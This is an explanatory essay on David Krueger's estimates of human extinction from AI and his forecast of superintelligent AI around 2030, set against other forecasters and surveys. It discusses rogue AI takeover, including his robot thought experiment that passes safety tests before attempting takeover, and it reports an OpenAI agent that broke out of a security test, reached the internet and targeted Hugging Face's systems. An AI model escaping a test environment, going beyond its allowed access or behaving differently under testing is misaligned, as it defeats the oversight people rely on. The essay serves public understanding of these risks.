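# David Krueger's views on the likelihood of human extinction from AI and on how soon superintelligent AI will arrive

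## Who is David Krueger, and how did he come to fear extinction from AI?

David Scott Krueger is an American machine learning researcher, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal and a member of Mila, Quebec's AI institute. In 2025 he founded Evitable, a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to build superintelligent AI. He is on leave from his university post for 2026. According to his Mila profile, his work focuses on reducing the risk of human extinction from AI through technical research as well as education, governance and advocacy.

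Krueger thinks humanity is more likely than not to end on the present course, as he told Mattila in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab* (2026), a pair of interviews with a writer skeptical of doomsday scenarios. He expects superintelligent AI in four to five years. By this he means AI that does everything humans can do, much better, and acts on its own.

Extinction here means the death of all humans. Krueger distinguishes it from disempowerment, in which humans survive but no longer decide how society is run. Existential risk, or x-risk, is the risk that humanity either goes extinct or permanently loses control of its future, though Krueger has at times used "x-risk" for extinction alone. His estimate applies if the world does not "course-correct", his term for action that stops the race to build superintelligent AI, above all an international halt.

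### The change of mind in 2012

Krueger worried about AI well before he thought it was near. He started at Reed College, in Oregon, in 2007. An admirer of the futurist Ray Kurzweil there persuaded him that the creation of AI would be the most important event in human history. The machine learning he then studied looked to him like glorified statistics, and he concluded that nobody knew how to build real AI. He tells this story in *Diary of a Doomer*, a 2026 post on his blog.

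Over the same years he lost faith in the idea that more technology makes life better. Economists had once expected a 15-hour working week, but people got climate change and the threat of nuclear war instead. Nobody wants these, but competition keeps everyone doing things that serve no one. Krueger thought the same pressure could lead people to replace themselves with AI bit by bit. He had also read arguments online, mostly from outside the field, about rogue AI, meaning a system that escapes human control and acts against human interests. They half convinced him. He doubted that a superintelligent system would necessarily want to take over, but he could easily imagine people building one that did, out of recklessness or negligence.

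In late 2012 Krueger watched an online course on deep learning by Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto. Deep learning means training large neural networks on data, and it is the method behind today's leading AI systems. Three years earlier, during a summer of neuroscience research in Houston, Krueger had heard a professor repeat the conventional wisdom that such networks don't work. Hinton's group had since won the most competitive contest in image recognition with a network called AlexNet. The course also demonstrated a network that wrote text one character at a time. Most of the text was incoherent, but the network invented plausible-looking words, which impressed Krueger more than the contest win.

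He also came away with an explanation of why deep learning worked where other methods had failed. A computer can make sense of data only if it represents the data well. A deep network's representation is distributed, so the network can use a neuron for each attribute instead of one for every combination of attributes. The representation is also layered, so representations of objects can build on representations of edges. And the network learns it, which matters because nobody knows how to program the right one by hand. If representation had been the obstacle, scaling up these networks might be enough to reach "Real AI". By his account, his estimate of how long that would take fell in one afternoon from a century or more to a couple of decades.

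Krueger's accounts of this change give different figures. In *Facing AI extinction*, an article for New Scientist in April 2023, he wrote that before 2012 he had not expected human-level AI in his lifetime. His earlier estimate was "a century away at least" in the blog post and "centuries" when he spoke to Mattila. His revised estimate was "a few decades" when he spoke to a Canadian parliamentary committee and a couple of decades in the blog post. Some accounts refer to human-level AI and others to superintelligent AI. In all of them, a remote prospect became one he might live to see. But the earliest account dates from more than ten years after the change, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

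In 2013 he began a master's degree at the University of Montreal under Yoshua Bengio, another founder of deep learning. He went partly to hear the experts' case against the extinction worry. He expected to find that they had good reasons for calm, looked forward to AI replacing humanity, or had not thought about it. Krueger says they mostly had not thought about it, though a few did welcome replacement. When a labmate asked over drinks what would follow superhuman AI, Krueger answered that it would "eat the earth", and the others looked at him as if he were crazy. Bengio attributed the public alarm to people reading too much science fiction, and pointed out that whales have bigger brains than humans but are not superintelligent. Krueger thought the whale comparison was a poor argument. Bengio has since become a prominent advocate of action on the risks he played down then.

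This is Krueger's recollection of a long dispute, and it would be good to have the other side's. He says the experts had no good counterarguments, but he was judging arguments he was trying to defeat.

### What he wrote before 2020

His oldest text on the subject is an email to the Montreal lab's mailing list, apparently from early 2015, which he reproduces in *Diary of a Doomer*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had put AI takeover in the news. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, had issued an open letter on research priorities, and Bengio had sent the list an article criticizing it. Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists, "although certainly not entirely". He wanted a "radical refocusing of research" on the risks. He thought political change was an even bigger priority, because nations, companies and individuals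 would think the immediate benefits of powerful AI outweighed its long-term dangers. He was not sure what anyone could do about that, and suggested, with a smiley, starting with world peace. In a footnote, he conceded that nobody had proved that an AI would seek power and survival by default.

The email gives neither a probability nor a date. Krueger told the Canadian committee that for most of his time in the field extinction was "a taboo topic" and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. "Taboo" is too strong a word for the lab in 2015, where his email started a thread of 66 replies, 21 from him and 11 from Bengio, at one of the best deep learning labs in the world. There is no reason to doubt his memories of mockery and charges of fear-mongering, but he was more hopeful about his colleagues that year than his testimony suggests. In the email he called the study of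 such risks a field "rapidly evolving into" a reputable one.

He later posted on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk, as capybaralet, a name still listed on his author page there. One early post, *Risks from Approximate Value Learning*, written by August 2017, concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. Krueger asked what happens if alignment almost succeeds. In his example, a robot learns human values well enough to fold towels, but every second there is a 1 in 100,000,000 chance that it decides to take over the world. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the robot has a roughly 73 percent chance of passing a year of safety tests without trying to take over. The average wait for an attempt is 100 million seconds, or just over three years, so the robot could seem safe, go on sale, and attempt a takeover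 later. Krueger chose the number to illustrate the problem, not to estimate the real risk, and the post gives no timeline.

A comment Krueger posted on 11 August 2017 comes closer to a forecast. He was responding to Dewey's *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017), an assessment of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studied the theory of safe AI. Krueger, who by his own count had been in the field for four years, doubted that either of the research programs under discussion would produce safe systems able to compete with unsafe ones, so he thought solving global coordination was "crucial". He asked Dewey whether the focus was on timelines shorter than 20 years, but offered no timeline of his own. He also wrote that the fundamental insights still missing were unlikely to be key to building highly capable AI, which is what one would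 expect from someone who thought deep learning could get most of the way there.

By December 2019 he had spent, by his own estimate, 100 to 400 hours discussing the subject with machine learning researchers. In *What I talk about when I talk about AI x-risk* he reduced his case to three claims. First, advanced AI raises the risk of human extinction by a non-trivial amount, "e.g. 1%". Second, reducing that risk takes progress on building safe systems, on knowing that they are safe, and on preventing people from building unsafe ones. Third, this work is an ethical priority because it matters a great deal and few people do it. He had tried the outline at an informal conference session, where three of the roughly thirty people who had shown interest turned up. The first claim got the least support. His listeners complained that it lacked a plausible, concrete story of how the catastrophe would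 happen, an objection Mattila still put to him in 2026.

The 1 percent was a minimum that Krueger hoped skeptics would accept, so comparing it with "more likely than not" doesn't show that his fear has grown fiftyfold. In the comments on the post, he explained that he meant more than 1 percent and had included the number only to show what "non-trivial" meant. He also wrote that he had lately been making almost no mention of his own estimates, because conversations went better without them. His private estimate in 2019 could have been almost anything above 1 percent. He said just as little about dates, and listed the belief that the case depends on short timelines as one of researchers' misunderstandings.

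Krueger's writings from the 2010s match his later account of the danger. He took extinction seriously, argued about it with colleagues at every chance, and blamed competition at least as much as technical failure. But those writings contain no timeline of his own, so the evidence that his timeline shifted from centuries to decades in 2012 is his later recollection.

### From researchers to governments and the public

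Krueger interned on Google DeepMind's AI safety team in 2018, stayed in Montreal for his doctorate until 2021, and then became an assistant professor at the University of Cambridge. While at Cambridge, he wrote in a statement for the Future of Life Institute that he had entered AI because of its effects on society, "x-risk in particular". He added that technical research was unlikely to play a decisive role. When Trazzi (2023) interviewed him for *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia, Coordination and Testing Intuitions*, he had seven doctoral students, and his group worked on aligning deep learning systems. But he did not think alignment would ever become good enough to be existentially safe. He said people would have to be able to agree not to build or release certain systems, which would take many more supporters, in universities and in the wider world, than those already convinced.

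The New Scientist article appeared three months later, prompted by a White House briefing at which the press secretary laughed at a question about whether everyone on Earth might die because of AI. Krueger blamed the experts' silence on the history of AI research. After several waves of hype had come to nothing, most researchers had by 2012 stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded and turned to narrower tasks such as autonomous driving. They dismissed outsiders who raised the alarm as ignorant, but often didn't know the arguments themselves. He then restated the worry from his 2015 email as a bet. Many people, he wrote, might deploy a system with a 99 percent chance of making them phenomenally rich and powerful, even if it had a 1 percent chance of killing everyone.

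In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence declaration that Krueger says he initiated. It reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the chief executives of the leading AI companies and hundreds of researchers. Krueger signed too, and is listed with his Cambridge post. He regards the statement as vindication after a decade of ridicule, and it does vindicate him on one point, because it showed that eminent scientists would put their names to a warning about extinction. But its organizers kept it to 22 words so that people who disagreed about much else could sign it. It gives no probability or date and does not call for a halt, so even someone who put the risk at 1 percent and the arrival of superintelligent AI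 fifty years off could sign.

Krueger hoped that governments would respond. Later in 2023 he joined the founding team of the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, as a research director. It was the first government body set up to deal with the risks of advanced AI. He left in early 2024, after about six months. He told Mattila that he left mainly because the job prevented him from speaking to the public as he had before, and because the institute's program of technical research and safety testing, which he thinks gives false assurance, seemed inadequate to the danger.

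He moved from Cambridge back to Montreal and Mila in 2024. In January 2025 he and several co-authors published a paper on gradual disempowerment, a process in which humans lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, government and culture. The idea is close to what he says he feared as a student. He started a blog for general readers that September, and in November he announced a nonprofit called Evitable, meaning "not inevitable". In *AI is not inevitable* he argued that the barriers to stopping the race are political rather than technical. In a notice the same day, *My new nonprofit Evitable is hiring*, he advertised for an operations manager, a communications manager and a chief of staff, but no researchers.

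Evitable says it works through high-profile media appearances, message testing, and partnerships with existing civic groups. In an appeal for donations, Krueger wrote that he wants people in ten years to look back on the race to superintelligence much as they now look back on slavery. According to his 2026 posts, he blogged every day in April, appeared in public with Senator Bernie Sanders in Washington, and demanded that OpenAI prove that an escaped AI had not left a copy of itself running on someone else's computer.

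In his 2015 email, Krueger ranked political change above research, but the most practical change he could suggest was world peace. In his testimony to the Canadian committee, he called on every nation to make preventing superintelligent AI its first foreign policy priority, and he proposed getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them.

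## How soon does he expect superintelligent AI?

Krueger expects superintelligent AI around 2030. When he launched his blog in September 2025, he wrote that "the real AI" was about five years away. He gave roughly the same figure in a January 2026 essay for a collection called *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Krueger, 2026). In two interviews that spring and early summer, he told Mattila that superhuman AI would probably arrive within four years. He also gave a forecast to the ethics committee of the Canadian House of Commons sometime after moving back to Montreal in 2024.

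| Date | Place | What he forecast | Years ahead | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 or later | Testimony to the House of Commons ethics committee | Superintelligent AI, including robotics, "if we don't do anything" | About 5 | 2029 to 2031 |
| 20 September 2025 | Blog launch | "The real AI" | About 5 | Late 2030 |
| January 2026 | Written essay | AI that surpasses human intelligence across the board, absent a course correction | Roughly 5 | Early 2031 |
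| April or June 2026 | Interviews with Mattila | Superhuman AI | Probably within 4 | Mid-2030 at the latest |
| April or June 2026 | Interviews with Mattila | Superhuman robotics | Maybe another 4 or less | Mid-2034 at the latest |

### Has the forecast moved?

Krueger's estimate fell from five years in September 2025 to four in June 2026, but the passing of time explains nearly all of the change. Someone who kept expecting superhuman AI in September 2030 would have said five years on the first date and a little over four on the second. The wording also changed, from a best guess ("about five years") to a date by which he thinks superhuman AI is more likely than not to exist ("probably within four years"). He gave no range with either estimate, so readers can't tell from them how likely he thinks it is to arrive in 2028 or 2040.

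Krueger told the committee that superintelligent AI would be able to do anything humans can do, "including robotics", and that it was about five years away. But he told Mattila that robotics lags behind the rest of AI and might take up to four years more. Superintelligent AI as he defined it for the committee might therefore not arrive until 2034, three to five years later than his testimony implied. I doubt he meant to revise his forecast, since a short opening statement to politicians leaves little room for such details. The difference matters to anyone checking the forecast in 2031, though, because superhuman software might exist by then without superhuman robots.

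The dates in the table also fit Krueger's recollection in *Diary of a Doomer* that in 2012 he settled on an estimate of a couple of decades, which would end in the early 2030s. But he wrote this in 2026, when he already expected superintelligent AI by about 2030, and hindsight could easily have moved the estimate he remembers closer to that date. Every forecast in the table dates from 2024 or later, so the table can't show how his view changed in the early 2020s.

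Two shorter figures are also linked to him. One comes from a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders held at the Capitol on 29 April 2026, as Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reported. According to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Krueger said that AI companies were trying to automate their own research to reach superintelligence, which he described as "something vastly smarter than humans within a couple of years". He could have meant the companies' goal or his own expectation, but the former seems more likely given what he told Mattila that same spring.

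The other figure comes from the notes to an episode of For Humanity, a podcast about AI risk. In the host's words, Krueger believes "we have less than five years to change course". This is a deadline for action, which has to fall before superintelligent AI arrives because, as he told the committee, stopping it takes international agreement and that takes time. Vennavally-Rao (2026) reported in *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’* that in September 2026 he was calling for an immediate and indefinite international moratorium on frontier AI.

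### What he means by "the real AI"

When Krueger entered the field, serious researchers avoided the term "AI" because it suggested a science fiction machine as smart as a person. They called their own work machine learning. After ChatGPT, "AI" came to mean chatbots. Krueger calls the older idea "the real AI", and expects such a machine to resemble a new, alien lifeform more than a chatbot.

Something like this is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. A reader of *The real AI deploys itself*, a post from the blog's first week, asked why he didn't use that term. The reply, apparently Krueger's, was that "AGI" had confused too many people and that others had co-opted it in too many ways. The complaint is fair, but his own term, "real AI", is also somewhat loose. In the post, real AI is by definition at least as good as top human scientists at learning from a few experiments,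 while the superintelligent AI of his testimony is much smarter than people at everything. He gives about five years for both, which makes sense only if he expects the second to follow soon after the first.

### Would society have time to adjust?

In *The real AI deploys itself*, Krueger argues that the real AI could change society faster than many people expect, because it would remove the shortage of skilled people who can overcome obstacles to adoption. He lists four reasons people give for expecting even very capable AI to change society slowly: it may need experience and experiments in the real world, businesses have to learn how to fit it into their work, leaders are slow to trust it, and regulation or bureaucracy can hold it up. He agrees that all of these matter for today's AI, but argues that skilled people can already overcome much of this friction and would do so faster if there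 were more of them.

An AI company could use the real AI as a team of superhuman scientists, consultants, salespeople and lobbyists. Customers could train it like a new employee by letting it shadow their staff, and the company could offer the first month free. Executives who distrusted it would come under pressure to adopt it once their competitors did. If regulation stood in the way, the company could copy Uber, which broke laws to expand quickly and gained customers whom politicians did not want to upset. None of this requires a rogue AI, because people would adopt it for the advantage it gives them. It could also happen very fast. Krueger notes that transistors are more than a million times faster than neurons, that copies of an AI can share what they learn, and that millions of copies can work together. He expects resistance to grow as AI becomes more powerful, but not enough to stop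 this.

One commenter objected that the world would first get a "Kinda Fake AI", meaning today's AI plus another year of progress, still brilliant at some things and poor at others. The commenter expected society to have largely adapted to it before the real AI came. The reply called this overoptimistic about the near term but conceded that frictions might fade before the real AI arrives, perhaps fast enough to cause record unemployment.

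I think Krueger is right that an AI that works better than any human and costs less would spread quickly. But the post mostly concerns the delay after such an AI exists, and there may be a longer delay before it does. The post's list of frictions comes with a diagram adapted from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, as earlier technologies did. According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, they think each advance has to wait until people have widely deployed the previous one. If AI needs years of use in hospitals and factories before it can match the people who work there, 2030 is too early, however fast it could spread afterward.

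Krueger answers that the real AI would by definition need little experience. That describes the system he has in mind, but we can't infer from it when anyone will build it. A better answer is that a lab can develop some skills, above all writing code, on its own without wide deployment. *Lab vs. Life* mentions the possibility that a superhuman coder would have general skills that carry over to other fields.

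Superhuman AI could also arrive soon even if adoption is slow. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates the time between AI that can handle nine in ten knowledge-work jobs and AI that clearly outclasses the best human minds in nine out of ten fields. He gives even odds that this gap will last less than four years and a one in four chance that it will last ten years or more. He expects adoption to take longer than the gap, so in most of the futures he imagines, superhuman AI arrives while people are still adopting human-level AI. This supports most of Krueger's conclusion without relying on the claim that the real AI deploys itself.

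### AI that improves itself

In 2026, Krueger most often describes superintelligence arriving through recursive self-improvement. In a radio interview summarized in *David Krueger on AI* (Chicago's Morning Answer), he explained that a company uses AI to improve its AI, then uses the better AI to improve it again, with people doing less of the work each time until the process runs without them. Many researchers predict that AI would then go from roughly its current level to vastly superhuman within weeks or months, because the work would proceed at machine speed. Krueger said that OpenAI and Anthropic are openly pursuing this and that no one should be doing it.

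The summary attributes the estimate of weeks or months to other researchers, and it is unclear how far Krueger shares it. If he does, his forecast depends almost entirely on when the companies can take people out of the process, because the time after that would add little to a forecast of four or five years. In a 2026 comment on LessWrong, Krueger wrote that if a rogue AI were already loose, nobody could stop it from improving itself without tracking down or containing every copy. In that case, progress could continue even if the companies halted their work.

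Krueger said at the Sanders panel that by April 2026 the companies were using AI to write almost all of their code. But research also involves deciding what to try and judging the results, so people could still limit its pace even if AI wrote all the code. And even if a lab automated all of its research, its AI might improve mainly at what the lab can measure. In most fields outside programming, labs need data from people using an AI to tell whether it is any good. Progress in those fields would then be limited by slow adoption, which Krueger expects the real AI to overcome.

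### How his dates compare with other forecasts

Forecasters who seem to disagree about AI timelines are often predicting different events. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) begins with an early event, the "automated coder", which is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, moved his median forecast for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. So Lifland expected automated programming at about the time Krueger expects AI that is superhuman at everything except robotics.

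Their forecast relies on a trend in the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. They previously estimated that this length doubled every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo now estimates 4 months and Lifland 4.5. Kokotajlo also decided that an automated coder would need to manage one-year tasks, rather than three-year tasks as he had previously required. On a simple extrapolation, that decision alone brings the date forward by about six months, so the forecast still depends a lot on judgment. But readers can see which judgments they made, whereas none of Krueger's forecasts in the table includes this kind of working.

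Kokotajlo and Lifland also forecast when AI will match or beat the top human experts at nearly all mental work, which is close to what Krueger calls the real AI. Their median forecasts for it moved about a year and a half earlier. Coding agents had improved faster than they had expected over the previous few months. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning money at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year by early February 2026, nine months after its release. This evidence favors short timelines like Krueger's, but most of it concerns programming, the skill a lab can most easily develop without wide deployment.

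Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, sounded more urgent. Wells (2026) reported in *Driverless* that Christiano told an audience in Toronto there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, that is, by late 2029. But Christiano may not expect superintelligent AI any sooner than Krueger does, because a high risk can be well under 50 percent and AI might take over without being better than humans at everything.

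Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch was far more skeptical of short timelines in *AI Timelines*, a 2023 discussion. He gave a median of 40 years for the automation of 99 percent of fully remote jobs, or the 2060s. Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy said 13 years, or about 2036, and Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, said four, or late 2027. Remote jobs need no robots, so these forecasts are best compared with Krueger's date for superhuman AI. Doing those jobs is also easier than being much better than people at everything, so the gap between Krueger's date and Erdil's is, if anything, larger than the apparent thirty-odd years.

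Those medians are three years old and may be out of date. By April 2026 Kokotajlo did not expect AI to take over even programming until mid-2028. Krueger's date of about 2030 is later than Kokotajlo's 2023 median and earlier than Cotra's.

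## How likely does he think extinction is?

Krueger thinks extinction is more likely than not, but he seems never to have given a percentage in posts, talks or interviews. His wording is the only guide to how likely he thinks it is, and that wording has varied in strength.

### What he has said since 2022

In his early statements, Krueger discussed whether it was reasonable to worry about extinction. In November 2022, Krueger (2022) shared a Twitter thread by the AI researcher Joshua Achiam, who accepted that existential risk was real but played down the chance that an AI would choose to kill people as a means to its goals. Krueger thought many people in AI safety underrated Achiam's points, though he had "several significant disagreements". In his New Scientist article in April 2023, Krueger wrote that it was not crazy to worry that everyone on Earth would die. Both statements are consistent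 with a risk estimate of 5 percent.

He was much blunter when he launched his blog in September 2025. He wrote, without attaching any condition, that the real AI is "going to lead to human extinction", probably within a few years of its development. But he added that "at best" it would cause near-total unemployment, which makes sense only if some people might survive, so he firmly expected extinction but was not certain of it. Since he expected the real AI around 2030, his prediction implies extinction in the early or middle 2030s.

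Krueger's most tentative recent statement is in his January 2026 essay, where he wrote that such an outcome was not guaranteed but "could be more likely than not". A few months later, he told Mattila that it was more likely than not, but added that there is "still a good chance that things turn out okay or even great" on the same course.

The strongest of these statements came first, the weakest four months later, and the one in between last, so they don't form a trend. The setting probably explains more of the difference than any change of mind. He started the blog to wake people up, wrote the essay in reply to a questionnaire about resilience, and gave the interviews to a skeptic who pressed him on details.

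His remarks to Mattila also limit how high his estimate can be. If "a good chance" means at least one in five, he can't put extinction above 80 percent, and any chance of surviving without power lowers that maximum further. On this reading, his estimate is between 50 and 80 percent, but this range is tentative because it relies on a casual phrase in an interview.

### Extinction and the other bad outcomes

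Krueger told Mattila that extinction is the outcome he worries about most. He also counts some futures in which humans survive without power among the worst cases. The population might shrink dramatically, humans might be stuck on Earth while AI explores the rest of the universe, or AI might treat them the way people treat pets or farm animals.

Krueger treats rule by the owners of AI separately. In that scenario humans still control AI, but people who don't own it can't get jobs, and the owners may or may not give them what they need to live. He expects this to come sooner and to be temporary. His reason seems to be that the people who gain the most from AI do so by letting it make their decisions, so owners who let AI decide how to spend their money would stay rich but lose control.

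He hasn't said how likely each of these outcomes is, and in the January essay he combined two of them, writing that humanity could be "completely disempowered and go extinct". The difference between disempowerment and extinction greatly affects the estimate. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has guessed that if AI took over, literal extinction over the next 300 years would be about 25 percent likely. On that guess, even if a takeover were certain, extinction would be only half as likely as Krueger's statement requires. So Krueger must think that a loss of control, whether sudden or gradual, usually ends in extinction.

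### What would count as a course correction

In the January essay, the course correction Krueger has in mind is an international ban on developing more powerful AI systems. In *Stop AI*, a post on his blog, he defines it as an indefinite global pause. He told Mattila that the simplest method would be to get rid of the giant AI data centers, the recent chips and the advanced techniques for making such chips. People would keep their phones and home computers and have time to work out the technical and social questions properly.

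He expects stopping AI development to be slow. In another post, *Stop AI Now*, he lists three steps: the US government decides to stop and approaches China and perhaps a few other countries, those countries agree on how to do it, and the rest of the world joins. Meanwhile, AI companies get richer and build more data centers, which makes stopping harder. He borrows Bengio's comparison of AI development to racing into fog that may hide a cliff. Krueger writes that there may be no cliff, but drivers who wait until they see one may not be able to stop in time.

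Krueger thinks weaker measures would help, but not enough. The United States could pause on its own more quickly, but he says such a pause "expires" once other countries catch up, and that nobody can count on solving the problem in the few months or years it would provide. Mattila suggested requiring a human to approve important decisions. Krueger replied that AI is software people can run at home, and that an open-source version of any dangerous system would probably appear within about a year. He said enforcing the rule would take unprecedented surveillance, which would give governments dangerous power and probably fail anyway.

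Some of his colleagues in AI safety want to keep building more advanced models for now, use them for safety research, and stop later. Krueger calls this "a 12-D chess move". The plan works only if people know when further development becomes too dangerous, stop before that point, and prevent anyone from undermining their ability to stop in the meantime, and he doubts that any of these conditions will hold.

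Krueger hasn't said what level of risk he would accept, but he has hinted at it. In *…but have the weights left the server?*, a post about an OpenAI agent that escaped from a test, he writes that other safety-critical industries demand failure rates like one in a million. A policy that cut the risk of extinction from 60 percent to 5 percent would still leave it at 50,000 times that rate.

The obvious objection is that the halt won't happen. A reader of *Stop AI* on LessWrong called dismantling the chip supply chain by international agreement "basically impossible", and worried that the damage could leave society unable to advance technologically. In his testimony to the Canadian committee, Krueger said that the supply chain is extremely concentrated and that cheaper ways to stop AI may exist. The concentration makes the job easier once governments agree, but it doesn't give them a reason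 to agree. Another comment on the post points out that Krueger considers only two kinds of plan, staying in control of powerful AI and not building it. Some people would instead build an AI that pursues what humanity would want on reflection, without insisting that humans stay in control forever.

### Why his estimate isn't an overall probability

Krueger's estimate assumes that the world doesn't correct course, so it can't be set directly beside an estimate that allows for the possibility that it does. An example with invented figures, none of them Krueger's, shows how much this matters. Suppose the risk of extinction is 60 percent without a course correction and 10 percent with one, and that there is a 30 percent chance of a course correction. The overall risk is then

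0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 42% + 3% = 45%.

Someone with these beliefs would agree with Krueger that extinction is more likely than not on the present course, but would put the overall chance of extinction at 45 percent. If the chance of a course correction were 70 percent, the overall figure would fall to 25 percent, even though the AI would be just as dangerous. With these risks, the overall figure is below 50 percent whenever the chance of a course correction is above 20 percent. Krueger's own overall figure can't be calculated this way because he has published neither the chance he gives to a course correction nor the risk he thinks would remain after one.

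*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains a related complaint about "p(doom)", shorthand for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. A high number could come from someone who thinks the world can't prevent the catastrophe, or from someone who thinks it can but won't. Krueger thinks it can, and he named his nonprofit after the idea.

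### How other people's estimates compare

In September 2026, after a colleague resigned in protest, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave his own estimate of the risk of extinction. Tom's Hardware reported it in *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, a headline that also quotes the colleague. Two months later, Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, spoke of a coin flip, according to *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026). The table compares their estimates with Krueger's and with two surveys.

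| Who | Outcome | Period | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krueger, spring or early summer 2026 | The end of humanity | None given | No course correction | More likely than not |
| 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk, February 2026 | "Human extinction or permanent human disempowerment" | Before 2100 | None | Median 25%, mean 34.1% |
| 738 attendees of two academic AI conferences, 2022 | "Extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" | None given | None | 48% of them said at least 10% |
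| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | None reported | More than 10% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | None given | The fastest and easiest path to powerful AI | About 50% |

The safety leaders look much less worried than Krueger, and some of them surely are. The broader outcome they were asked about should raise their estimates, but they could also allow for government intervention, which should lower them. Their estimates ranged from 5 to 95 percent, and nine of the 59 gave 70 percent or more. One respondent put extinction itself below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. The organizers invited people who already worked on such risks, so AI researchers in general would probably give lower estimates.

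The conference survey shows that many researchers took the danger seriously in 2022, but not how many agreed with Krueger, because answers of 10 percent and 90 percent both count toward the 48 percent. In a forecasting tournament, experts and forecasters estimated the chance of extinction caused specifically by AI by 2100. Leaving out the seven people who answered zero, the 5th percentile of their estimates was about one in a million and the 95th was 37 percent. Krueger's estimate is above nearly all of theirs, though it is conditional and theirs were not.

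Hubinger's figure is easier to reconcile with Krueger's than it looks, because "more than 10 percent" is a minimum and covers only ten years. Christiano's is the closest match since he also described what would happen if people pressed ahead, though he was talking about takeover rather than extinction. In 2023 he estimated a 20 percent chance that most humans die within ten years of AI making human labor obsolete, and a 46 percent chance that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future by then. The second figure includes outcomes in which most humans survive, so it shouldn't be quoted as his estimate of mass death.

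Estimates can be hard to compare, even when they come from the same person. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives Hinton's estimate of extinction as 10 to 20 percent, but in 2024 he said that he personally thought the existential risk was more than 50 percent. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* warns that conditions, periods and definitions of doom all vary. The estimates still suggest that Krueger is at the worried end of the field but is not alone there, since Kokotajlo said in 2023 that AI doom was 70 percent likely.

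### Would a smaller risk justify the gamble?

Krueger's case for a halt doesn't depend on the risk being above 50 percent. He told Mattila that things might turn out well, but asked why anyone would gamble with the future in this way and called it "completely reckless and insane". In *Stop AI* he grants that nobody knows whether any of the dangers will materialize, and says this "just means we shouldn't risk it".

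Suppose, again with invented figures, that the risk of extinction is 5 percent and a halt would cut it to 1 percent. With about 8 billion people alive, the halt would save 320 million lives in expectation. A skeptic has to argue that the risk is tiny, that the halt would fail, or that its downsides would be similarly large. Mattila mostly makes the last argument. He fears that governments would gain extraordinary power over information and private business. Krueger told the Canadian committee that even losing advanced chips would be well worth it given the risk.

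Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more afraid of people using AI to oppress, hurt and kill each other. This is a weak argument against Krueger's proposal, because in *Stop AI* Krueger also gives reasons to stop that don't depend on extinction, such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power in authoritarian governments or AI companies.

Other skeptics doubt that current methods can produce anything so dangerous. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, considers AI doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". In *Stop AI Now*, Krueger names LeCun and the AI critic Gary Marcus among the experts who think today's approaches are fundamentally limited. Krueger replies that this is only their opinion, many other experts disagree, and "we just don't know". He adds that a limited system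 could still be dangerous. For example, lacking a sense of smell probably wouldn't stop a superintelligent AI from taking over the world.

This is a good answer to anyone who is sure that AI is safe, but it doesn't support his own estimate. If nobody knows whether current methods will lead to superintelligent AI, that may be a reason not to take the risk, but it isn't a reason to think extinction is more likely than not.

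### After the OpenAI agent escaped

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on some of its most advanced models had broken out of a security test and reached the internet. The agent then targeted the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*. Some observers praised OpenAI for its frankness. "I will celebrate when they stop putting my life at risk," Krueger said, as Common Dreams reported.

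Krueger demanded proof that the agent had left no copy of itself elsewhere, though he didn't think it likely that one existed. He admitted that he had at first kept quiet for fear of seeming alarmist or ignorant. A reader of the post on LessWrong objected that others had already asked OpenAI to release the agent's records, which would contain evidence of any copying. Krueger replied that the likelihood didn't matter, because it was up to OpenAI to show that there was no copy. He also questioned whether the records were sufficient, whether anything could have tampered with them, and whether OpenAI should rely so heavily on AI to investigate.

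The escape is good evidence that a leading company can lose control of an agent without noticing for days, but it is weaker evidence about extinction. The agent was trying to complete the cybersecurity test it had been given, and the computer scientist Alan Woodward told Scientific American that it was not really running amok. Security experts Hall interviewed for *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* thought the incidents called for tighter oversight rather than panic.

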